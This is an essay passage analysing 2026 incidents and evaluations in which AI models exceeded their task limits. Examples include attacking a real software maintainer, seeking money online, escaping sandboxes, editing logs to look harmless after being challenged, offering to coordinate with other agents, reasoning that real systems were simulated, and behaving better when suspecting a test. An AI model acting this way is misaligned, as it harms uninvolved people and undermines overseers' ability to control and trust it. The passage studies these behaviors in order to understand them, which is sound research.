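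Persistence is enough to produce some of the behavior that the argument for leaving predicts. In one incident that Anthropic investigated, Mythos 5's task was only to find one piece of data, but it looked for money online because a step in its plan cost money. This is instrumental resource-seeking on a small scale, and it came from a task with a clear stopping point.

### Forgetting an instruction and overriding it

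OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. This may help explain why its model published the results of the training task. The user had told it to report internally, but it followed the public benchmark's rule that participants post their results publicly. It might have forgotten the user's instruction, or remembered both and prioritized the wrong one. A reminder would help in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

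An experiment at AISI comes closer to separating the two. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, cut off the record of the most serious run just before Mythos 5 acted against the maintainer of a piece of public software, a real person with no connection to the exercise. A model can take in only so much text at once, so in long tasks software periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 statements to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and uninvolved, then let the model continue in a simulation.

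With all 16 statements in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

The explicit instruction had a large effect, but information about who would be harmed had no visible effect. Mythos 5 seems to have been influenced somewhat by being told not to do something and much less by the reasons for not doing it. In the three remaining runs, the model probably didn't forget the instruction, because it was in the text the model was working from. In one of those runs, it reasoned about the contradictory statements in the summary and then went ahead.

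If Mythos 5 ignored the instruction in 3 of 25 runs, the sample is so small that its true rate in this situation could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that operators would usually put such an instruction in the prompt, where the model might give it more weight. But the result is bad for a developer who relies on a written rule to keep an AI in its domain, because even a rule that works in most runs may not be enough if a single failure could do serious damage.

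### Did the models think the outside was simulated?

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents in its own testing mainly to operational failures. Its models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and the company inferred that they had attacked real systems because they thought those systems were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said.

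Anthropic found that separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to read each piece of evidence as coming from a real system when they saw it without the history of the task. During the incident, Mythos 5 had several times responded to signs that the internet was real by noting that its next step would work either way. Making the evidence clearer had little effect on its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, and then the model stopped.

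Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between what the model answered and what it did. After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that continuing the attack was harmful and out of scope. But when it went back to the task, it continued the attack just as often as before. An agent that had made an honest mistake should stop once it has enough evidence to answer correctly.

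The model's arguments were also biased. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 sometimes treated dates in 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although it was 2026. It also argued that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This assumes the attack was part of the exercise, which is the point in question. Honest errors would probably have gone in both directions. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors, so lack of ability does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task.

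The evidence is less clear for other models. Most of those tested kept attacking in some situations where they answered that the attack would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Mistaken beliefs explain more of the behaviour of two other models in Anthropic's incidents. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped when it discovered its mistake. It may have stopped only by chance, because it continued in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had been included in the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

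Developers could make a limit less vulnerable to biased reasoning by making it depend less on the AI's judgement. An AI with the rule "do not affect the real world outside this machine" can convince itself that the outside is not real. The rule "do not act outside this machine, even if you think it is a simulation" would still apply if the AI reached that conclusion, though the AI could find another excuse to ignore it.

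### Did any model have a lasting aim to gain resources?

None of the assessments supports this explanation. Anthropic found no evidence in its own four incidents that agents had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with each other or tried to evade oversight. Its separate assessment of Mythos 5.1 describes violations in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and these also served the user's task.

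The test at AISI was more troubling. AISI reports that one agent edited the record to look harmless after someone challenged its activity, and that an agent left messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise. Both actions helped with the exercise, so they do not show that an agent had a lasting aim to gain resources, though an AI with such an aim might well do both.

It would be stronger evidence if an AI gathered resources its task didn't require, kept them for later, or sought them during many unrelated tasks. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of its models' work for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. This suggests that such incidents are rare, but it would not reveal an aim that had never led to one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues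 that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected in its models, relying partly on experience with earlier ones.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the incidents are serious even if the systems had no hidden aim. He told Stokel-Walker that similar behavior in several companies' systems suggests the problem is hard to fix, since the companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent it and have not managed to.

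### Evidence that training helps

Developers have had some success training models to respect limits. OpenAI trained its long-running model to remember instructions and found that it then followed them through longer runs. The company has seen no serious circumvention since it restored limited access. It had also added a system that monitors whole runs and can pause them, so training alone may not explain the improvement in actual use.

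Anthropic tests whether its models will go outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5 used something from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 went outside less often than Mythos 5 in this test, even though it is more capable at security work.

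These figures do not show what caused the fall, but a comparison of training methods provides better evidence. When Anthropic added more alignment exercises to a model's reinforcement learning, the model showed less biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. The company found no single cause of Mythos 5's behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had favored models whose false conclusions let them finish their tasks, but Anthropic found that biased reasoning did not become more common during training.

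AISI's larger test had more mixed results. The researchers put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and recorded how often each model tried to attack somebody outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason the model gave for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
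| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also reports that the rate fell sharply in Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 but rose with each new OpenAI model, so new models do not automatically respect limits better than old ones.

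An attack rate of zero can also be misleading. GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack, but the main reason it gave was that it expected practical obstacles, which is closer to inability than restraint. Its more capable successors might have gone further partly because those obstacles hindered them less.

How often a model keeps to its limits also depends heavily on the test. Mythos 5.1 attempted an attack in 0.3% of AISI's simulated runs. When Anthropic recreated its own incident, Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time and Mythos 5 did so about 80% of the time. Anthropic's test gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real, and the task had no solution within its scope.

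### When a model suspects a test

A model may behave better when it suspects researchers are testing its alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of being tested in only 2% of runs, while newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. They could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict.

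The effect could be large. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of scenarios and always keeps to its limits when it does. If it oversteps in 3.1% of all scenarios, it must overstep in 31% of those where it doesn't suspect a test, which is not much lower than 39%. These numbers are illustrative, and the actual effect could be much smaller.

Looking only at runs in which the model never mentioned a test may not exclude every run in which it suspected one, because models don't write down everything that affects their behavior. When AISI's researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time, far more often than it had mentioned one while working.

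A test can also overstate the danger, because a model that thinks nothing it does is real may do things it would avoid in the real world. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behavior as evidence of misalignment. Mythos 5 had called a real person simulated, so a model that says nothing is real may not behave differently when something is.

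### How much this shows about a superintelligence

The systems in these incidents were general models working on tasks people had assigned. None had been given a domain-limited goal or built like BoMAI, so their behavior is not evidence against those designs. It is better evidence about whether systems trained to finish tasks keep to their limits. AISI (2026) defines alignment to include respecting the limits an AI has been given, and by that standard several of the most advanced models of 2026 were not reliably aligned.

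Mythos 5 could recognise the right answer when asked, but on long and difficult tasks it often failed to act on it. This also supports Barnett and Gillen's worry that an AI may keep a constraint only until it works hard enough on a problem to see the advantage of breaking it. Knowledge of human values, which Thorstad finds reassuring, is therefore not enough unless it guides what the AI does under pressure.

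The falling rates, on the other hand, suggest that developers can strengthen restraint while making models more capable. But they may not be able to strengthen it enough for a superintelligence. An AI that overstepped in 3.1% of scenarios would have about a 96% chance of doing so at least once in 100, if the scenarios were independent. Ordinary work presents far fewer temptations than a test designed to provide them, but a superintelligence might find opportunities there that weaker systems miss. It would also have less reason to stop at the practical obstacles that deterred GPT-5.5.

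Extrapolating from current systems is also risky because behavior may not change smoothly with ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that a model's capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A superintelligence would probably be very good at recognising tests. If it cared about what happened after testing, it could have reason to keep to its limits until its developers trusted it, so a perfect record would be weaker evidence of restraint than the same record from a less capable system.
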